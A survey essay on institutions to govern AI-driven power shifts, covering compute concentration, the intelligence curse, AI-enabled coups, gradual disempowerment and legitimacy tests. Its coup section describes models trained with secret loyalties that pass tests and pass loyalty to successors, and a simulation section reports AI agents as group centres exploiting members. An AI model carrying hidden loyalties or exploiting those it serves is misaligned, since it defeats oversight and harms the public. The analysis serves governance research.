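# Institutions for governing shifts in power caused by AI

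## Power, governance bodies and the tasks they would have

Institutions for governing power shifts caused by AI are organisations or standing processes that would track how AI changes who can make others comply, and act on what they find. The subject draws on political sociology, international law and the history of bodies built for other purposes, such as inspecting nuclear plants or investing oil money. It matters because AI may come to do work for which employers, armies and governments have always needed many people, and because a small number of companies own most of the hardware that AI runs on.

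### What power is

Power is the ability to get others to do, or accept, what they otherwise would not. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, uses a similar definition taken from the sociologist Max Weber, in which an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist.

Both definitions concern power over people, which is different from the power to do something. A company that discovers a drug gains the power to treat a disease, and nobody loses anything. If patients have no other drug and the company can set any price, it also has power over them. AI adds to both kinds of power, often through the same system, so a body that tried to stop every gain in power would also stop most of AI's benefits.

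In *The Sources of Social Power*, Michael Mann traced power to four sources. Ideological power comes from organising knowledge and meaning. For example, a congregation gives up meat for Lent because a priest asks it to. Economic power comes from control over how people make and distribute what they need, so an employer can move a shift to six in the morning and the staff will turn up. Military power is organised violence, and drivers stop at a checkpoint because the soldiers have rifles. Political power is a state's regulation of its territory from a centre, as when a family doesn't alter its house because the council refused a permit.

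Most social theorists work with three of Mann's four sources of power. According to a chapter in Hall and Schroeder's collection *An Anatomy of Power*, the most distinctive part of his model is that it treats military power as a separate source. This separation is useful for thinking about AI because someone other than the elected government could command an automated army. One source of power can also be converted into another, though imperfectly. Phenomenal World's introduction to Mann's work describes the sources as interacting while keeping an essential autonomy. A rich donor can pay for an election campaign, but a senior tax official with the power to ruin that donor may be unable to afford a flat in the capital. No single number, such as market share, can therefore measure an actor's power.

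### Four shifts

A power shift is a lasting change in who can make others comply, whether or not anyone intended it. AI could plausibly cause four.

Power may move from labour to capital. Workers have leverage, which is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, votes or obedience. If software does a job for less than the wage, the income goes to whoever owns the software and the computers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists this among the risks for countries that fail to invest in skills and labour-market institutions. The panel also notes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. This is a reason to doubt that displacement would be permanent, but a weaker one if AI can learn the new jobs too.

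Power may also move from citizens to states, if governments need the cooperation of fewer taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. It may move from governments to companies. Stead and Hobbs describe a firm that controls computing or models on which ministries and critical systems depend, and uses this position to dictate terms and resist regulation. Power may also move between countries, if one economy far outgrows the rest or one country gains a military lead that cancels other countries' deterrents. The United Nations panel finds that most member states already depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

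Countering one of these shifts may worsen another. If a government takes over its leading AI company, it reverses the shift of power towards companies but may speed up the shift from citizens to the state. Breaking the company up instead may let a foreign rival take the lead.

Power concentration is a power shift that leaves a small group able to act without the consent of others. Some of it is deliberate. Stead and Hobbs's examples include hacking an AI system, giving it hidden loyalties, and seizing control of it by force. Much of it could be a side effect. Training the most capable systems takes so much computing that only a few organisations can afford it, and thousands of firms could weaken labour by automating their accounts departments, without any of them intending to. The difference matters for institutions because a law against plotting to gain power would not cover concentration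 that nobody planned.

Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases where AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people and the new order sustains itself so that nobody can contest or reverse it. This irreversibility distinguishes such cases from an ordinary monopoly or a bad government, and it is the main argument for building institutions early.

### How concentrated chips and computing are

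The best figures on concentration are for computing capacity, because it is the easiest AI input to count. Most of them come from the research group Epoch AI, including those in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The standard source on chip-making is market research, such as Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026), which covers foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs.

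| Stage | Who | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making chips under contract | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% of revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (US) | Over 60% of AI computing power | Early 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Owning AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of AI computing power | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Owning AI chips | Google alone | About 25% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
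| Owning AI chips | All Chinese companies | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Hosting large AI clusters | United States; China | About 75%; 15% | May 2025 | Epoch AI |

Concentration is rising at two of these stages. TSMC had 68% of foundry revenue at the start of 2025, and the five American owners had 63% of computing power at the start of 2024. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint Research's estimate of 73%. Both estimates cover all chips, including those for phones and laptops, so they probably understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips. Stead and Hobbs put its share of the most advanced chips at around 90%.

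The United Nations panel also reports that the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power among the top 500 AI supercomputers, and China for 15%. These shares match Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, so they were probably more than a year old when the panel published them. That is a long time in this field, since Epoch AI finds that total capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

China's 15% share counts computing performance located in the country, while its 5% share counts chips that Chinese companies own anywhere. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Adding smuggled chips alone seems unlikely to raise it much. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, compared with a world total equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch AI uses as its unit.

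AI companies don't always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6 million, or some 30% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, some of which also compete with them.

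Countries outside the leading ones have very little data centre capacity. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, found that only 32 countries host data centres of the kind that advanced AI development needs. The World Bank found that in June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity in data centres that rent space to outside customers, while low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

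These shares show where a few owners could deny everyone else access and where a government could intervene to influence AI, but they are not in themselves power over anyone. Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI computing, yet its official exports to China paused when the US government tightened export controls, which in Mann's terms was political power overriding economic power.

### Six tasks, and one company with a large lead

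A governance body is an organisation or standing process with a defined mandate to make, inform or enforce decisions that bind others. Governing a power shift would involve six tasks: seeing the shift coming, deciding legitimately what should happen, binding the powerful, verifying that they comply, sharing the gains, and correcting or dissolving the body itself. One body could do several, but probably none could do all six well.

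Suppose one company's AI systems begin to do most of its research, and within a year its models are far ahead of everyone else's.

Somebody has to notice a lead in AI while it is still small, but there is little public evidence to go on. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Its whole range for OpenAI lies inside that one, so outsiders cannot say with confidence which of the two had more. They know even less about unreleased models. A body with this task would need the right to demand figures from companies. The United Nations panel describes a wider "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it.

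The body must then decide what to do about the company. Its options include leaving it alone, making it license its models to competitors, taking a public stake in it, limiting its training runs, and nationalising it. Each option would leave some people worse off, and many of them may live in countries whose voters have no say over the company. So the body needs legitimacy, meaning the right to rule, as distinct from the skill or force to do so. Philosophers disagree about what gives an institution this right.

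A governance body's decision has to bind a company that may be richer than most states. This requires a check, which is anything that lets one party block, delay, expose or reverse another's use of power. If the company rents its computing, a regulator can act through the cloud provider. Google doesn't rely on an outside provider, because it has about a quarter of the world's AI computing and designs its own chips, so a regulator would have to act on its chip supply, electricity or legal right to sell.

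Verification means checking that a party keeps a rule or an agreement, rather than taking its word for it. If a company had to give notice of any training run above a certain size, inspectors would need to be able to find a run spread across rented data centres in three countries. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented chips to the company that rents them out and miss smuggled chips, and a company trying to evade the rule would look for the same gaps.

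Even perfect obedience would not spread AI's economic gains. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Sharing the gains requires separate tools, such as taxes, a public shareholding that pays dividends, or cheap access for poorer countries.

Finally, the governance body itself needs limits, because a body strong enough to restrain the most powerful company in the world is itself a concentration of power. This task is easy to leave until last but probably should not be. If competitors catch up after two years, the body would still have its staff, budget and authority over training runs, even though the reason for them has gone. An expiry date on its mandate would help with this. The body could also be captured, meaning steered by the interests it is meant to govern, for example if its inspectors expect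 their next job to be at the company. Courts or outside reviewers who can overrule the body would help with capture.

Proposals for AI institutions have mostly neglected self-correction. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. These models cover foresight, decision, binding, verification and sharing fairly well, but none has self-correction as its function. The review leaves the rules for updating an institution's mandate as an open question.

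### Kinds of body and kinds of evidence

The candidates, existing or possible, are these:

- International control, standards and science bodies inspect facilities, write common rules or assess evidence across borders, as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) do.
- Jointly owned international projects pool the money and votes of several states in one enterprise, such as the physics laboratory CERN.
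- Independent agencies are public bodies whose heads the government of the day cannot dismiss at will; many central banks are examples.
- Transitional bodies hold or supervise political power while a country changes regime.
- Sovereign wealth funds are state-owned investment funds whose returns serve public purposes.
- Company structures include the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.
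- National AI oversight offices test models or enforce AI law within one country.
- International AI bodies include the United Nations panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025 to inform governments without prescribing policy.
- Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot to reflect a population, who hear evidence, deliberate and recommend.

Four kinds of evidence can help us judge which of these institutions could work. One is theory, which we can use to explain how a check on power fails and which conditions a fair body must meet. But we can't use it to estimate how large an effect will be, and a theoretical argument may rest on an assumption about AI that turns out to be false.

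The historical record shows what real bodies did under pressure, but the cases are few and the famous ones tend to be bodies that survived. *International AI Institutions* warns that people who argue from organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed, as states now tend to extend old institutions instead of founding new ones. It also relays an objection to copying the IPCC, which followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments. AI has had no comparable assessments, and companies hold much of the data that researchers would need.

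Observing the AI bodies that exist in 2026 avoids the problem of analogy. But these bodies are young, and none has had to restrain a company with a lead like the one above. The United Nations panel found dozens of governance instruments in use but little measurement of whether they work. Experiments and surveys with the public, the remaining kind of evidence, can compare designs under controlled conditions and show what people would accept. But participants give up nothing by answering, and a government or company with power at stake may behave differently.

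## Theories of how AI weakens existing checks on power

Most checks on power depend on people being able to refuse to cooperate. A government that wants to jail its opponents needs police officers to make the arrests, and a company that wants to hide a dangerous product needs its engineers to keep quiet. Four arguments describe how AI could remove the need for such cooperation, or put one group so far ahead that refusing to cooperate with it would achieve little. The arguments differ on who would end up with the power, so they lead to different recommendations for institutions.

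### Rulers who need fewer people

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from two reasons why governments and employers invest in people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state funded by income tax collects more when its workers are healthy and literate, so it builds clinics and schools. A software company that is short of programmers offers them free meals and laundry.

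If AI did most jobs for less than a human wage, the public could lose its leverage over rulers, even if no ruler wished it harm. Employers would stop hiring, and tax revenue would come increasingly from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. A new school would no longer pay for itself, because its pupils would never earn a taxable salary. Their parents would have less money to campaign with and no work to withhold in a strike. If AI also staffed the police and the army, a revolt would be much harder to win.

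Drago and Laine compare this future with rentier states, which get their income mainly from selling a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. Such states often develop worse than countries without the resource, a pattern known as the "resource curse", but they can turn out very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain that autocrats share the wealth when they fear a revolt if they don't.

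Drago and Laine think AI could have a stronger effect than oil because it doesn't run out and because oil states still need people to run their ministries and guard their palaces. They would treat it as a warning sign that the curse is taking hold if taxes on AI companies in other countries climbed towards the share of state revenue that oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%). In 2022, all corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A monitoring body could track this at low cost, though it would have to separate the effect of automation from ordinary changes in tax rates.

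Drago and Laine oppose both a global authority that licenses AI training and a single national AI project, because either would control the main means of production and have no incentive to give up that control. They would rather fund defences against engineered pandemics and hacking, so that governments have less reason to centralise. They also favour spreading tools that make workers more productive, speeding up courts and legislatures, reforming campaign finance, and possibly creating a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in highly automated companies.

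### How far the oil comparison holds

Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and the second-highest score on the Human Development Index. Drago and Laine accept this and attribute it to timing, because Norway was a stable democracy with a competent, honest bureaucracy before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. If AI works the same way, the quality of a country's institutions before automation matters more than how much money AI brings in.

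But Norway offers only limited reassurance, because about 70% of its state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army and tax office. Its experience shows that a democracy can handle a large additional source of revenue, but no historical case shows what happens when a state could function without its citizens altogether.

The resource curse itself is also disputed. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a "familiar though controversial proposition". Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political version may exist only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rise of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource revenues and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

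An oilfield also keeps most of its value whatever other producers do, whereas an AI developer has to keep spending because a competitor's better or cheaper model can wipe out its profits. Competition might therefore stop any AI company from living off rents. The gains could instead go to chip makers, cloud companies or the businesses that use AI. But shareholders own all of these, so competition between companies wouldn't restore the leverage that workers had lost.

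The case of Oman suggests that the threat of revolt might protect people even in autocracies. Drago and Laine reply that rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people, that a ruler who gives benefits out of fear can later withdraw them, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts easier to spot and defeat. The last reply is the most important because the first two already applied to Oman, where child mortality fell anyway.

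The oil evidence supports a weaker version of the argument, in which income that doesn't depend on citizens gives rulers a reason to neglect them, but good institutions can outweigh that reason. The stronger claim, that AI would overwhelm even good institutions, rests on reasoning about automated work and automated force, and oil provides little evidence about either.

### Seizure by a small group

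Lost leverage would probably take years to change a government, while a coup takes days but normally needs accomplices. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace human accomplices, even in established democracies. They describe three routes to such a coup.

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. No officer is left to refuse an illegal order.
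- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI company train a model that behaves normally in tests but serves them when it matters. The army later buys it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people inside a company or government keep the best systems for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons design, while everyone who might stop them has weaker tools.

Secret loyalty is the hardest of these to guard against. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models it helps build. Inspectors who arrive after the first model has been retired might have only its successors to examine.

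One theory is that AI weakens the check that comes from needing many people's cooperation. Large projects have depended on that cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. A coup needs far fewer people, and 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded other forces not to intervene. So a plotter wouldn't have to automate a whole army, and a rule that keeps most soldiers human might not prevent a coup.

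Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures need a body with technical inspectors who answer to neither the company nor the head of government. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight without such independence may make a coup by a company harder but a coup by officials easier.

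Such a coup might not succeed. Armed forces have their own motives to test weapons carefully, and a plotter who isn't sure that the AI will obey him would be taking a huge risk. Seizing one government also leaves all the others in place. Still, mature democracies almost never have coups, partly because the people whose help a plotter needs would refuse, and automation would weaken that protection even if nobody was planning to exploit it yet.

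### Drift without a plotter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a coup or anyone acting maliciously. It argues that societies serve human needs because people influence them in two ways. People do so deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies, cultures and states cannot run without them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

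Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn by working. If AI does the work, more of the economy could consist of automated firms selling to one another.

Culture has also had a check on harmful ideologies, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going. In government, officials and soldiers use their discretion to soften bad orders, and automation would remove that discretion.

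These systems can restrain one another, as when a government regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same links can also spread damage. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. Even well-meant fixes in one system can shift the problem to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it restores people's spending, but they now rely on the state for their living and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the state also restricts manipulative AI content, it gains more say over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control of the state would help with that, but it would also leave policy more exposed to any influence AI-made culture had on voters.

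In this argument, the balance between institutions therefore fails as a check on power, as does the leverage of individuals. The result could be mild at first. People might be richer than ever and still vote, but have less and less influence over the direction of the economy or the law. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic needs.

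Many of Kulveit and colleagues' recommendations are for measurement, which a standing scientific body could carry out. They suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They also propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, required human oversight of critical decisions, AI delegates that represent individuals, and international coordination. But they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment.

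*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power, identifies a premise they share, that AI keeps improving as this happens. This assumption is a weak point because mass unemployment could bring strikes, hostile governments or war, any of which might stop the building of data centres long before the loss of power was complete. But if incomes rise while influence falls, as in the milder version, many people may see nothing to protest about.

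### A runaway lead

The remaining argument is that automated AI research could remove competition as a check on power. A company can't dictate terms as long as customers and governments can turn to another supplier. But each generation of AI systems would speed up work on the next, so the first developer to automate its research could keep widening its lead over the others.

For example, Company A might be six months ahead of Company B when its AI begins to make research five times as fast. By the time B reaches the same point, A has made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. B then speeds up too, so it is still only six months behind in time, but the gap in capability is five times what it was. The gap widens further if the effect keeps compounding, and narrows if improvements become harder to find or B copies A's methods.

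80,000 Hours also describes a company or country "outgrowing the world". No company today earns as much as 1% of world output. If one reached 1% and then doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would pass half of world output in about seven years and 99% in about fourteen. It would have to hold its monopoly throughout, and suppliers of chips, land and electricity would have to keep selling to it without demanding a large share of the gains. Both conditions seem hard to meet, especially once governments notice.

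The 2026 evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is mixed, including the evidence from Google DeepMind. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

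The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has put more emphasis on AI's contribution. The News International reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks.

These statements are compatible, since AI can speed up work that people still guide. But neither shows how much faster the research has become. Frequent releases show how fast a lab ships products, not how much each one improves. Coding is also only one part of research. If coding took a third of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would finish 1.5 times as fast, and the experiments would still have to wait for computing power. AI may also help a lot while the lab needs that help just to keep up its old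 pace as problems get harder. By autumn 2026 AI had taken over much of the coding at Google DeepMind, but it remained unclear whether this had sped up research as much as the argument requires.

Faster research wouldn't give any AI company a lead if every company sped up at once. A body that wanted early warning of one pulling ahead would therefore need to compare research speed across companies. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring transparency about capabilities, sharing the best systems with trusted parties such as Congress and outside auditors, and building data centres in democracies other than the United States.

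### Whether competition, human bottlenecks or law would hold

Competition and the spread of AI address some of these arguments better than others. If many companies have similar models, nobody has a runaway lead, and a plotter's targets can defend themselves with equally good tools. But workers lose leverage whether the AI that replaces them comes from one company or fifty. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition even drives this loss, because a firm or army that insists on human judgement falls behind one that doesn't. An institution that only broke up monopolies would therefore not prevent it.

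People may also stay necessary for longer than these arguments imply. Some work depends on local knowledge or physical skill, and many parents will want a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that demand for teachers won't help if nobody has an incentive to fund schools. This partly assumes its conclusion, since parents who can still vote could make a government fund schools. They accept that human bottlenecks could last at least a few years, and they want to extend that period so that political institutions have time to adapt. The jump from 44% to 91% at Google took five months, which is a reason to be wary of relying on any one bottleneck.

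Experts don't have a firm estimate of how long people will stay necessary. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the 50% date for automating all occupations was 2116, so a change of wording moved the answer by 69 years.

The four arguments show that a path exists, by linking steps that each follow from an incentive people already have, but they don't show how likely the whole path is. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 33%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 77%. Nobody can tell those two cases apart by reasoning alone, and the steps probably aren't independent. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing while stressing its high uncertainty. That ranking is defensible if the harm would be very hard to reverse,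 but it is a judgement about stakes, and someone who finds the early steps implausible could reasonably disagree.

Laws could keep people in key roles even after AI becomes cheaper. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards and serving as senior executives, and they want the ban in place before companies are tempted to give AI these powers. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries without such rules may grow faster.

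This seems too pessimistic as a general claim about law. Rich countries ban child labour although children are cheap to hire, and the ban has lasted because voters care about it and inspectors can recognise a child. A requirement for human oversight would be harder to enforce. An inspector can easily confirm that every director of a company is a person, but will struggle to tell whether they decide anything or just sign what an AI system has drafted.

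## Theories of what makes such a body legitimate and correctable

Any body strong enough to restrain a leading AI company could also abuse that strength. Political theory offers tests for judging a powerful body and several ways of arranging power so that someone can correct it, though these don't remove the risk of abuse.

### Six tests

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) draws six tests from older theories of authority. He treats each as necessary, so a body that fails any one of them has a serious defect.

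- **Legitimacy** is the right to rule. The philosopher John Rawls held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, for reasons they can follow. David Estlund adds that expertise alone doesn't give anyone this right: a doctor may know what you should eat, but can't padlock your fridge. Joseph Raz's standard is easier to meet. For him, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can judge this from its track record.
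- **Accountability** is the duty to disclose and justify decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Rost takes this three-part definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens.
- **Corrigibility** comes from AI safety research, where it describes an AI system that cooperates with people who correct it or shut it down. For an institution, it means that identifiable people can overrule or dissolve it.
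- **Non-domination** is the condition of not being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Philip Pettit, who developed the idea, would say that a slave with a kind master is still not free.
- **Subsidiarity** means taking decisions at the lowest level that can handle them, partly because communities value governing themselves.
- **Resilience** means that when one institution fails, the rest keep working.

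Rost tries each test on an existing arrangement, then on an imagined AI system with authority to govern.

| Test | Existing example | Result there | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Partly fails, because its method is a trade secret | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Largely passes | Unsolved; depends on technical progress |
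| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | Worked while others could enforce the limits | Unsolved; depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | European Commission | Some domination remains despite many checks | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Weak, because the objections are only advisory | Fails; better design might fix it |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | More layers of protection, but weak enforcement | Fails; better design might fix it |

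Central banks do well because their accountability has several independent parts. Even if a bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a different one.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) also rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each test. Regulation of medical AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is strained on one test. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, which Rost includes as a model for AI, fall short on two. Sentencing software and the EU's AI Act each fall short on three, the UK's AI Security Institute on four, and AI companies' voluntary commitments on all six.

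Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six arrangements, legitimacy in four, and corrigibility and resilience in three each. Rost suggests that good design can improve corrigibility and resilience more than it can improve non-domination and legitimacy. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since legitimacy and corrigibility differ by a single case and Rost was the only rater. He also notes that the arrangements governing the most capable AI tend to have the weakest legal powers, so he can't tell whether the AI's capability or the weak powers cause the strain. Corrigibility in these ratings means the power to halt an AI system, so the FDA's "strong" rating doesn't show that anyone could correct the FDA.

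### Rule by a superintelligent system

For the last column of the table, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one narrow task such as verifying treaties. People can suspend or dissolve it, they must renew its mandate regularly, and it at least tries to do its job. He still finds four failures that come from the arrangement itself, which better engineering would not fix.

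Rost thinks institutional design could fix two of them, resilience and subsidiarity. A single system is a single point of failure, but several systems could check one another. Subsidiarity fails because the system's remit would keep growing. Legislatures would give it more work because it did its first job well, it would exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and few problems fall neatly within one remit. Rost's remedies are a constitution that is hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. Human agencies also tend to outgrow their mandates, so these remedies would be useful even if AI systems never governed.

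Legitimacy and non-domination would need new theories. If nobody could follow the system's reasoning even with full access to it, the system couldn't justify its decisions to the public in Rawls's sense. People also couldn't effectively contest a decision-maker that outperformed them at everything, whatever their legal rights.

One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so a system defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but his verdict on the system's legitimacy still follows almost directly from how he defines it. He accepts that if the system's reasoning were merely hard to read, the failure would become a technical problem.

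The more useful result for the near future is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require overseers who can judge for themselves what they oversee. All three therefore weaken when overseers lose that ability. A regulator has already lost some of it, for example, if it needs an AI company to explain the company's models.

### Separated powers

One answer to the dilemma is to divide power so that nobody has enough to dominate. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing it among four actors: people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. They count an AI system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it, as when a fraud detector freezes a bank account. This definition is based on the system's role in society, so the system doesn't have to be conscious to qualify.

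Each actor in the framework can hold five kinds of power, which are close to Mann's four sources, with ideological power split into control over what counts as fact and control over how people interpret it. Each actor can also check the others. Voters can remove a government, workers can strike against a company, a state can ban an AI system, and a company can limit what its own systems do.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to support these checks with local and central institutions. Communities could veto the use of AI in their area, and any authority given to an AI system would expire unless someone renewed it. Central oversight bodies could demand documents from companies, and the law could bar AI entirely from some decisions, such as those on asylum claims and criminal sentences.

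They warn that such a system could turn into "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They propose keeping the central bodies lean and giving them high authority, but this brings back the original dilemma.

A more basic objection is that automation could take away the leverage people need to do their share of the checking. An AI system also usually isn't independent of the company that owns it, so nobody can rely on it to check that company. The framework is more useful for finding missing checks than for working out how a group would regain lost leverage.

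### Many overlapping centres

Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the theory of polycentric governance, in which many bodies make and enforce rules with some independence from one another. In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom contrasts this with a monocentric system, where a single office has the final monopoly on legitimate force. He counts American federalism as polycentric, so the theory overlaps with the separation of powers. The main difference is that the Ostroms match each body to the scale of the problem it handles. For example, an international body might track smuggled chips while a city decides whether its schools may use facial recognition.

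Ostrom argued that agencies with overlapping territory may do different work, as the FBI and local police do. He was responding to reformers who wanted to merge the many small governments of American cities because they assumed overlap was wasteful. Studies of American policing in the 1970s supported him, finding no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

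Polycentric systems can also fail, and the political scientist McGinnis warns against presuming that many centres will produce an orderly result. Ostrom set out conditions for such systems to work efficiently. Each body's jurisdiction has to match the scale of the problem, the bodies must be able to cooperate, and they need some way to settle disputes. He later added a fourth condition, shared rules that someone can enforce. These conditions are hard to meet for AI, since no court can impose a ruling on both the United States and China.

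Polycentric governance has advantages for AI. According to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), jurisdictions that try different rules find out sooner what works, and a company has to spend more to capture many bodies than one.

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, argue mathematically that large bodies are harder to hold to account. In their model, *m* members share a fixed cost *κ* equally, and one of them, the centre, decides for the rest. If a member leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises by *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)). This increase is 1/6 of the total cost in a group of three, but only 1/870 in a group of thirty. The centre of a large group therefore loses very little if it mistreats a member and they leave.

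The threat of one member leaving keeps the centre honest only if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ / (*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)).

Here *d* is what the centre gains per round by exploiting one member, *L* is the number of rounds before members may leave, *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round, and *α* is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves. With the values Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose for their simulations (*κ* = 1, *d* = 0.4, *L* = 5, *δ* = 0.99, *α* = 1), the right-hand side is about 48.5, so the largest accountable group has seven members. Groups also need at least three members for the savings to outweigh the loss of control, so thirty people would need between five and ten groups. If members had to stay for ten rounds instead of five, the largest accountable group would shrink to five.

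They then had 30 AI agents, all running GPT-6 Luna, play this game in ten simulations of 20 periods each. At least two groups of three to seven members existed in 117 of the 200 periods. But the centres took 92% of the gains from cooperation when the agents started out independent, and 104% when they started in one large group. In the second case, ordinary members were worse off than if they had stayed alone. Exploited members always left, but the centres could often replace them.

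This is evidence against relying on exit alone, though not against Ostrom's theory, because the agents had no court or other way to enforce shared rules. In AI governance, exit may even help companies rather than the public, since a company can move to a country with looser rules but the public can't move away from what the company's models do.

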